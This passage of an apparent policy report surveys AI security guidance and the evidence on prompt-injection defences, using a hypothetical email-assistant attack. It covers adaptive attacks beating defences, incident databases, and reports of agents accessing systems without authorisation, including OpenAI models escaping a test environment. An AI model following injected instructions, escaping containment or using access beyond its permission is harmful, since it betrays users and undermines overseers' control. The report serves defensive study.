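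A limit of ten keeps the list short enough to read, but it encourages people to treat any risk left off it as optional. Security Innovation's *What's Old with the OWASP Top 10* describes an imaginary bank telling a customer that the money is gone because the thief used a technique outside the top ten. Andrew van der Stock of OWASP told IBM that the order of the web list hardly matters, and that its ten items are a good place to start but "not the endpoint".

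The format works against that advice because ten numbered items look like a checklist. The LLM entries describe risks, and an organisation can't turn them directly into a test plan. A company could mark prompt injection as handled after installing a filter similar to the one that failed in Copilot. Which risks make the list also depends on how OWASP ranks them. If it had ranked them by incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped off the list and every checklist copied from it.

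## What do the guidelines tell defenders to do, and do the defences hold?

OWASP's lists help a developer decide what to worry about first. The company with the email assistant can turn to government agencies, industry groups, standards bodies and the law for instructions on what to do next. Much of their advice is the same, and the documents differ mainly in how precise they are and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

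### Advice, control lists, standards and law

Most of the guidance is voluntary. In 2022 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published principles for securing machine learning. In November 2023 it and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led work on international guidelines that cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Also in 2023, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a framework that starts with ordinary security practices, then adds practices specific to AI and to particular sectors.

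Few companies had agents when these documents came out. On 1 May 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand released joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). In one of its examples, which is close to the merger email, a phishing message contains a prompt that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and give them only low-risk tasks.

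NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. Its Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general framework for managing cybersecurity risk to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attackers who use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) released a preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026. In autumn 2026 the status on the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, was still "Reviewing Comments".

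The other project will produce "overlays", selections from NIST's general catalogue of security controls adapted to five uses of AI. The overlays for language-model assistants and for single agents would suit the email assistant. So far, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* consists of a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026 that covers only predictive AI. "Super Intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI. An executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project in October. Older documents keep the old wording, so people looking for NIST's advice now have to search for both terms.

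Industry groups write lists of controls, which are also voluntary but closer to what an auditor could use. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes an AI Controls Matrix that companies can use to assess themselves and their suppliers. CoSAI's risk map links risks to controls and to the people responsible for them. CoSAI has also published a paper on securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

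ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the more demanding of the formal standards. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw anything that conflicts with it. It has 13 principles, each divided into provisions that use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the 2023 guidelines and a British code of practice. Companies can ignore it unless a contract or a law refers to it.

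The international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, took longer. Work on it began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, and ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026. Its stated aim is to inform organisations about threats to AI systems and describe how to detect and mitigate them, so it sounds more like a reference work than a list of requirements.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it doesn't bind anyone yet. Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk obligations, which most companies had expected to take effect that August. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as employment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

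The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so software that screens job applicants is probably high-risk and an ordinary email assistant probably isn't. Article 15 would then cover the hidden instruction in David C's CV example but not the merger email, which could do far more damage.

### How an attack becomes a requirement

Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses terms from the taxonomies. It requires providers to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, "adversarial examples or model evasion", and confidentiality attacks. The list doesn't include prompt injection, though it might count as evasion, which the Act describes as an input designed to make the model err.

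One paragraph of law doesn't give engineers enough detail to work from, so the EU relies on technical standards to supply it. If the European Commission accepts a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the part of the Act it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing these standards.

OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a free, 383-page guide, produced by volunteers, to threats against AI systems and the controls for each. It is one way the taxonomies reach such standards. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* gives the aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and its roadmap includes contributing the finished text to ISO/IEC 27090 and to work on the AI Act. OWASP now says the Exchange has shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the Act.

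This account comes from OWASP itself, and outsiders would have trouble checking it. The Exchange has given up its copyright, so a committee can copy a passage without asking or giving credit. That helps the text spread but makes it harder to trace.

The ETSI standard's links to other documents are easier to trace, because most of its principles begin with a list of related documents. Of the first 12 principles, ten refer to the AI Exchange, seven to the 2023 guidelines and five to the mitigations in ATLAS. Only one refers to the NIST taxonomy, and it cites the superseded 2023 edition. ETSI includes these references to show links between documents, so they are only a rough measure of influence. Still, they suggest that people who write requirements find lists of safeguards more useful than a classification of attacks.

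The taxonomies describe data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in public data, and the guidelines turn that description into useful instructions. ETSI requires developers to document where their public training data came from, and recommends that they record the web address and collection time of each item. If someone later reports that an attacker poisoned a certain site in March, the developer can check whether the training data includes anything collected from that site then. An auditor can also ask to see the record.

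The guidelines cover prompt injection less clearly. ETSI mentions the indirect form in its introduction, but its examples of attacks to consider in threat modelling are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. ETSI also asks developers to check that a model's outputs don't give operators or end-users unintended influence over the system, but that wording doesn't cover third parties such as the sender of the merger email.

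A more general provision does cover the email. Under it, developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. No assistant built on a current language model could meet that requirement if it were read literally, and according to another part of the standard, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. An assessor would presumably have to accept evidence that the company had tried to meet the requirement.

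### The email assistant under four documents

Four safeguards recur in this literature: limiting the assistant's permissions, separating trusted from untrusted text, asking a person to approve actions, and keeping logs. The table compares David C's post for the NCSC, the five-country guidance on agents, the ETSI standard and the AI Act. The last column applies only if the assistant counts as high-risk.

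| Safeguard | NCSC post | Five-country guidance | ETSI standard | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | No privileged tools while the model processes strangers' email | Strict privilege controls | Only the permissions that the system's functions require, after a risk assessment ("shall") | No specific rule, only a general duty of cybersecurity |
| Separating trusted from untrusted text | Mark outside text as data, to make attacks harder | Isolation, in general terms | Check and sanitise data and inputs ("shall") | No specific rule |
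| Human approval | Not among the recommended steps | For high-impact actions | Make human oversight possible ("should") | Human oversight |
| Logging | Log enough to spot suspicious activity | Continuous monitoring | Log system and user actions ("shall") and analyse the logs ("should") | Record-keeping and logging |

Logging is the easiest of these to audit, since the auditor can ask for the logs. ETSI requires a company to keep logs but only recommends analysing them, so a company could comply without anyone reading them. Reading them is worthwhile because, as David C notes, attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

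Least privilege is also easy to check, but ETSI's version would let the merger email through, because the company bought the assistant to search, summarise and send mail, and those functions require all three permissions. The danger comes from using them together while an outsider's text is in the prompt. David C's rule lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An outsider has no right to search the company's mailbox or send mail from an employee's account, so the assistant loses both permissions while it is reading the outsider's message.

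An auditor could test this stricter rule once the company has written down which tools are privileged and who counts as a stranger. The auditor would put an outside email in the prompt, trigger the send-mail tool directly and check that the surrounding software blocks the call. The email's wording wouldn't matter, because the test doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

An auditor checking the separation of text can confirm that the software marks outside content, but not that the model will treat it as outside content. Human approval has a similar weakness, because the auditor can confirm that a dialogue box appears before the assistant sends anything, but not that a busy employee reads it.

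### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and try again, and they allowed themselves plenty of computing power. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. These are some of their results for defences against prompt injection:

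| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks text in the prompt, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
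| Runs a second, hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The success rate of fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against the two defences in the first row and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Spotlighting is the Microsoft technique that David C suggests for marking outside text. He recommends it only as a way to make attacks harder, and a stronger recommendation would be hard to justify after these results.

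Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could beat each defence, not how long it would take, so the high percentages don't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails would get through. Their automated attacks on detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which few outsiders would get from a company's mail system. The team still considers detectors useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. The company should therefore keep its filter, but plan for when someone gets past it.

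Agents that browse the web are no better defended. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences including detectors, warnings in the prompt and guards that check each proposed action against the user's task. The 360 test pages imitated ten real websites and contained misleading pop-ups. The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights, and could revise a page up to ten times. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as entering a password, before the defence raised an alarm. The average success rate was about 92%, both for agents that see only a screenshot and for those that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

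*AutoDojo* (2026) found much the same pattern with an automated attacker. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on every model tested, but adaptive attacks succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that had done well against the fixed ones.

### Better models help, up to a point

A company can also choose a model that is harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

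These rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, partly because they include every failed draft, as the rates from the LLMail-Inject contest do. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the success rate ranged from 2.5% against Opus 4.5 to 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The replayed attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor.

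All of these models are now old. The organisers have repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer results elsewhere suggest that the easy attacks have stopped working. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack succeeded in two of 80 scenarios and an adaptive one in six, with a limit of 25 queries. Both rates are far below 90%, though 25 queries is a low limit.

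Even a low rate leaves a problem, because an outsider can send as many emails as they like. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*,

which is about 63% for 200 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. Nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score, so in some settings persistence may be useless. A company has no easy way of knowing whether its own assistant is one of those settings. On the other hand, contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and an outsider would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to work.

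### Limits outside the model

This evidence explains why recent guidance assumes that somebody will eventually fool the model, and the theoretical limits described earlier support the same assumption. David C advises designers to focus on safeguards that restrict what the system can do and don't rely on a language model. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

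The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. With the merger email, it would work roughly as follows:

1. One model sees only the employee's request for a summary and writes a short program: fetch the week's mail, summarise it, show the result.
2. Another model reads the emails and writes the summary, but it has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against fixed rules.

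The outsider's message may still distort the summary, but the program has no step that sends mail, and nothing in an email can add one.

The results are mostly encouraging. *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks on agents built with small language models. Progent, a simpler system that checks each tool call against a list of permissions, let through 676. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an attack designed to beat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. The researchers call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because they wrote one kind of attack by hand and a better one might succeed more often. The test also reveals little about email, because attacks on the office application, the closest of the three to the merger case, failed even without a defence.

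The most worrying evidence comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted CaMeL and Progent to command-line agents and tested them with five models. Neither reduced successful attacks by a statistically significant amount. The only added defence that helped was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, which Nasr and colleagues had broken.

The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A rule such as "this task may not send mail" is easy to enforce when sending mail is a separate tool. A command line is a single tool that can send mail, delete files and do almost anything else, so a rule about which tools the agent may use can do little to allow some of these actions and block others. If this explanation is right, the guidelines' advice on permissions works only to the extent that the company has divided the assistant's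 powers into separate tools.

Systems of this kind also seem weaker when a model makes part of the security decision. *AutoDojo*'s attacks worked better against defences with a learned component, such as DRIFT, which uses a language model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. *CapLite* similarly found that defences with model-written security rules completed more tasks but let more attacks through. *CapLite* proposes a rival design without such rules, which is a reason for caution, but its finding agrees with *AutoDojo*'s, and both fit David C's preference for safeguards that contain no language model.

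### The price of safety

These designs stop attacks by restricting what the agent can do, which also blocks some useful actions. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on newly generated test cases succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. A filter called PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks and preserved 90% of the tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than the filter.

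Many companies would choose the filter based on those figures. They could regret it, because the work of Nasr and colleagues suggests that an attacker who studied the filter would succeed far more often than 7.5% of the time. But an assistant that fails at nearly three-quarters of its work isn't a realistic product either, and employees would probably find a way around it.

CaMeL also used 93,700 tokens per task in *CapLite*'s tests, compared with 28,000 for an agent without any defence. CapLite needed only 17,100 and let no attacks through, so strong defences may not always need so many tokens. The loss of usefulness may be harder to fix. CaMeL and CapLite both completed under 30% of tasks while under attack, and the three more permissive defences in the comparison completed only 35% to 41%.

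Part of the loss is probably unavoidable, because some jobs require an agent to take instructions from the text it reads. A fixed program can handle "Summarise this week's mail" but not "Deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the right actions then depend on what the messages ask for. For a job like that, the company has to accept some risk, narrow the task or have a person approve each important action.

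Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies behind the five-country guidance want people to keep approving high-impact actions. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised individuals to review and approve what their agents do. Human approval is sensible, but there is less evidence for it than for the technical defences. Nasr, Dziemian, Zhang and their colleagues all tested agents that acted without human approval, so their experiments can't show how many attacks an employee would have caught.

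One of the contest's scenarios suggests that an employee who approves high-impact actions would miss attacks that use only minor ones. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a message from outside contains an instruction to mark a notice about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant sends nothing and needs only a permission that any email assistant would have. Few companies would class marking a message as read as a high-impact action, so nobody would be asked to approve it, and the user would see an ordinary summary with one item missing.

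## What record of real attacks do the taxonomies rest on?

The attack in that contest scenario would probably go unrecorded, because the user would never learn that an item is missing. Yet the frameworks depend on recorded cases. MITRE labels a technique "realized" only after a real incident, and OWASP gives incident records a quarter of the weight in its ranking.

### How ordinary security keeps its records

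Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web server and reports it to the manufacturer. An authorised organisation, often the manufacturer itself, gives the flaw a CVE number and publishes a record of the affected versions. Administrators can then check whether their version is affected and install the fix. The record usually assigns the flaw to a class in CWE, which lets analysts count how often programmers make the same mistake. The record usually also includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

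For a flaw whose damage stays within one component, version 3.1 of CVSS calculates the basic score roughly as

score = ease of attack + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)],

where *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. Ease of attack is about 3.9 at most, for an attack over a network that needs no account, no special conditions and no action by the victim.

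Companies also exchange threat intelligence, including "indicators of compromise" such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of the server that controls it. Standard formats such as STIX let one company's software read another's reports and block the same file.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 CVE entries for 2025 and quotes a forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

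### When the flaw is a model's behaviour

Some prompt injections fit the system well. One GCVE entry covers a flaw in the coding platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The entry lists the affected versions, and customers could fix the problem by upgrading. In August 2026, GCVE listed a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt bypass human approval of the agent's code. Amazon corrected it in version 0.8.5. In the Amazon case, at least, programmers could repair the software around the model without changing the model itself.

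The CVE Board's minutes describe a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get a CVE number. According to the playbook, most problems arise in applications, not in models. NVIDIA takes this view even when someone copies a model by collecting its answers, and blames applications that allow unlimited queries or reveal too much in each answer. It considers only deliberate poisoning a grey area, because a backdoor can be a reproducible flaw in one particular model.

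The system works less well when no line of code is at fault. An analyst who replays the merger email may get a harmless summary, because a model can respond differently to the same input. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, points out that when an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no fix to deploy and no signature for other companies to look for.

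Severity depends heavily on the deployment. A prompt injection that is as easy to launch as CVSS allows scores 5.3 if it can only slightly distort a chatbot's summary of public web pages, 7.5 if it makes an email assistant leak confidential mail, and 9.8 if it controls an agent that can read, change and delete everything on a server. The wording of the attack could be almost the same in all three cases. Organisations can adjust a CVSS score for their own systems, but a model's developer can't publish one number that suits all its customers.

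Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws face a similar problem. TianPan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues that if a company gives every prompt injection the same severity rating and payment, minor reports bury the dangerous ones, and the best researchers go elsewhere.

It can also be unclear who should act. In the merger email example, one company may have trained the model, another given it a send-mail tool, and the employer switched it on. If the model's weakness affects dozens of products, a report to one vendor leaves the others exposed. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a system for sending a single report to everyone affected. In July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

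CWE has a dedicated class for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which MITRE (2024) added after a submission from the security firm Praetorian and earlier proposals from two other contributors. But counting only flaws filed under CWE-1427 would miss the Copilot flaw, which INCIBE and GCVE file under other classes.

### What the public collections contain

The table describes four collections that record flaws or incidents in AI systems. Their sizes come from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Trend Micro), *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

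| Collection | What it records | Size | Deliberate attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Flaws in products | 2,130 AI-related entries in 2025, 4.42% of that year's total | No count, because a flaw can get an entry before anyone uses it |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Weaknesses in models, datasets and systems | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | Some, but no published count |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Harms and near-harms | 1,366 incidents in March 2026; numbering reached 1618 by the end of July | About 3 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 |
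| MITRE's incident-sharing site | Confidential reports from companies | Not public | Not public |

CVE is by far the best-organised record, but it mostly lists vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit rather than actual attacks. The entry for Amazon's agent tools, for example, lists no known exploitation.

AVID depends on contributors, and all its vulnerability entries date from 2022 and 2023. It also covers much more than attacks. One of its two reports from 2025 concerns a model that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country, which is a bias problem with no attacker. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to report AI security incidents, does find attacks in AVID, including malicious software packages and ways to evade malware detectors.

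AIID is larger because it collects press reports about any kind of harm. Two of the three attacks in the table used prompt injection. Someone hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate an AI system called Galileu, and a user of the social network X sent a prompt in Morse code that reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In the third, people reportedly took over well-known Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot. The count of three is based on the entries' titles, so reading the full entries might change it slightly.

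Many more of the entries involve deliberate wrongdoing, but the culprits use AI as a tool rather than attack it. Of the 148, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 political influence and 12 sexual images. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies the whole database, similarly finds that malicious actors are the largest group and that the vast majority of their cases are fraud, scams and manipulation. Filtering AIID for malicious intent would mostly return cloned voices and fake celebrity endorsements, which are outside adversarial machine learning.

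The numbers also reflect the curators' choices. At least a dozen of the new entries concern Kosovo because Atherton, who warns that such clusters don't measure how often harms occur, searched the local press there. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, note that neither AIID nor AVID has a structured severity score. They propose one that combines likelihood and impact, then adjusts for how the system is deployed. The adjustment is sensible, but AIID's counts can't supply the likelihoods the score needs.

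AIID has a category for security vulnerabilities and attacks, so a curator could in principle separate attacks on AI from other incidents. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports contain only basic details such as title, date and deployer, and that the optional labels are inconsistent. The MIT project uses language models to add labels. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), several models did as well as expert reviewers on a test of ten incidents. However, the experts were not a very firm standard, because their agreement with each other on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

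MITRE's reporting site seems closest to what a taxonomy of attacks needs. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* says companies can use it to confidentially report model tampering, malicious data and voice cloning. But outsiders can't easily tell how many companies have used it.

International reporting standards may not fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO have considered building on it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's website, warns that the framework lacks information needed to handle cybersecurity problems, which could keep security professionals from adopting it.

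### Fingerprints for models and prompts

Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecommunications company Orange reviewed the literature to see whether these collections could support threat intelligence for AI. They judged ATLAS and AIID the most mature and reliable sources, and found AVID promising but short of contributors.

The record is weakest in evidence that a security tool could use automatically. For malicious model files, the team's table of examples contains four fingerprints from two repositories on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Collections of malicious prompts are larger but vary in quality. On the advice of the security company HiddenLayer, the team recommends four datasets, including one of about 60,000 labelled samples. It advises against others, including HackAPrompt, which has 602,000 samples but no labels to separate attacks from harmless text.

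Ordinary fingerprints are also easy to evade, because changing one byte of a file gives it a completely different fingerprint. The team therefore suggests "fuzzy" methods, which give similar files similar fingerprints. A tool could extract features from each model's weights, turn them into a short string of ones and zeros, and count the positions where two models' strings differ. A small count would suggest that one model is a modified copy of the other. Security companies already use related methods on malware. Fuzzy methods might help with stolen or altered models, but probably less with prompt injection, because an attacker can write the same request in entirely new words. The team leaves designing and testing indicators for AI to future work.

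Even the review's own figures show that the record of real attacks is unreliable. The review cites an analysis of 500 attacks from a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", but ATLAS has only a few dozen case studies. It also cites 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from ATLAS and AIID, although some ATLAS cases are researchers' demonstrations.

### Why companies keep quiet

A company that reports an attack on its AI system may frighten its customers and provide evidence to a regulator or a future opponent in court. Other people may also learn the attack from the report. An email that fooled one assistant may work on other assistants, as many of the replayed contest prompts did. An ordinary security advisory, by contrast, usually comes with a patch.

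Public disclosures tend to be late and incomplete. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Manifold Security has compiled 59 public cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Others can't try to reproduce a failure without knowing which version was involved. When a disclosure doesn't explain the cause, analysts can't tell whether an outsider manipulated the agent or it went wrong by itself, so they can't clearly place the case in a taxonomy of attacks.

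Some delays happen because the company has not noticed the incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI found this in August during a review of 50 petabytes of data but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The company has accepted that it should have acted faster.

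Legal duties to report don't yet solve the problem. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials considered the incident below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

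### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Hugging Face break-in also led to an industry proposal. Days later, NVIDIA announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, and on 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the alliance's plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and elsewhere wrote the draft. They modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that collects confidential reports and looks for lessons in them.

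Under the draft, members would report cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

- as soon as possible: tell the affected organisations
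- 72 hours: tell customers about a credible exposure of their data
- four business days: send SAFE a confidential first report
- 30 days: publish preliminary findings where appropriate
- 90 days: provide an update on repairs

SAFE would study the reports for recurring failures and publish tests, detection rules and recommended controls. Members would preserve the prompts, tool calls and permissions involved. The merger email would probably qualify, because the assistant leaked confidential information and the draft applies regardless of intent. SAFE would then have a record connecting the leaked mail to the message that caused the leak, a connection that might be missing from a victim's own report.

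Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the record, because an agent that tests a boundary but fails to cross it rarely makes the news. A failed injection is also useful for a taxonomy because it shows which safeguard worked.

Confidentiality addresses two of the reasons companies don't disclose attacks. It limits the damage to a company's reputation, at least until the public report, and lets defenders study an attack before imitators see it. It doesn't remove the risk of liability, and Axios reports that SAFE gives companies that come forward no formal legal protection. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that under the draft, regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, so a court could demand the evidence that members preserve. The aviation scheme removes names before a report enters its database. An NVIDIA executive told Axios there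 had been "very little pushback", but the companies most worried about lawsuits are the least likely to join the discussion.

Since August, the alliance has made more visible progress on membership than on the exchange. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that the Linux Foundation, which now runs the alliance, was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" more companies. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced that GitLab had joined but did not mention SAFE. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members. The Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments that autumn.

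The US government is working on its own process for reporting incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and appointed an official to design a way to do so. In November the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The existing law protecting companies that share information about digital threats dates from 2015 and was due to expire in December 2026.

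Much of this new effort concerns agents that misbehave without an attacker. In October, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoored model because it counts them as instructed. Excluding them is reasonable for studying loss of control, but it leaves out the cases that a taxonomy of attacks most needs.

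### What missing cases do to a catalogue

Missing reports affect labels and counts differently, because MITRE needs only one known case to label a technique "realized". If each real attack independently has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, a technique that criminals have used 50 times is almost certain to have a public case, while one used five times has only a 41% chance. The labels are fairly reliable for common attacks but lag behind new ones, so a low label is a poor reason for a company to ignore a recent technique.

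Counts are less reliable because some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Suppose half of all thefts from trading bots become public, but only one in 50 email injections does. Ten recorded cases of each would then represent 20 thefts and 500 injections. A ranking based on such counts, as OWASP's partly is, would treat the two risks as equal.

A thin record could also mean that attacks are rare. *Position* took that view in December 2024 and called this an ideal time to start collecting cases, before attacks became common. Better reporting would help show whether attacks are rare, but people can only report the attacks they detect. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that the usual monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may not capture prompt injection. According to ExecutiveGov, their priorities include recording what happens while a model reasons and acts, so that investigators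 can examine it afterwards.

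## Do the taxonomies agree, and can they be joined?

Even complete records would be hard to combine if companies filed the same attack under different names. One company might use a NIST identifier, another an ATLAS technique and another an OWASP risk, and an analyst would have to work out which entries refer to the same attack. A crosswalk is a table, prepared in advance, that matches the entries of one framework to those of another. Data poisoning is a good test of a crosswalk because all three frameworks cover it but divide it differently.

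### One attack, many entries

The NIST index by Vassilev and colleagues gives five identifiers to attacks on training data and three more to attacks on the model itself. The five differ in what the attacker wants and in whether the attacker controls the labels. "Data poisoning" is the everyday name for all five, but in the index it is also the name of one of them, NISTAML.013. A backdoor is therefore data poisoning in the everyday sense but does not belong under that identifier.

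ATLAS has a technique called Poison Training Data, which applies whatever the attacker's purpose, and a separate entry for publishing a poisoned dataset and waiting for others to train on it. A security analyst has good reason to separate them, because the publishing happens on somebody else's website and won't appear in the victim's logs. OWASP's list for language models covers data and model poisoning in a single item.

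The table below matches eight attacks to entries in the three schemes. "Exact" means the entry describes the attack and little else. "Partial" means the entry is much broader than the attack or covers only some cases of it.

| What the attacker does | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP language-model list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
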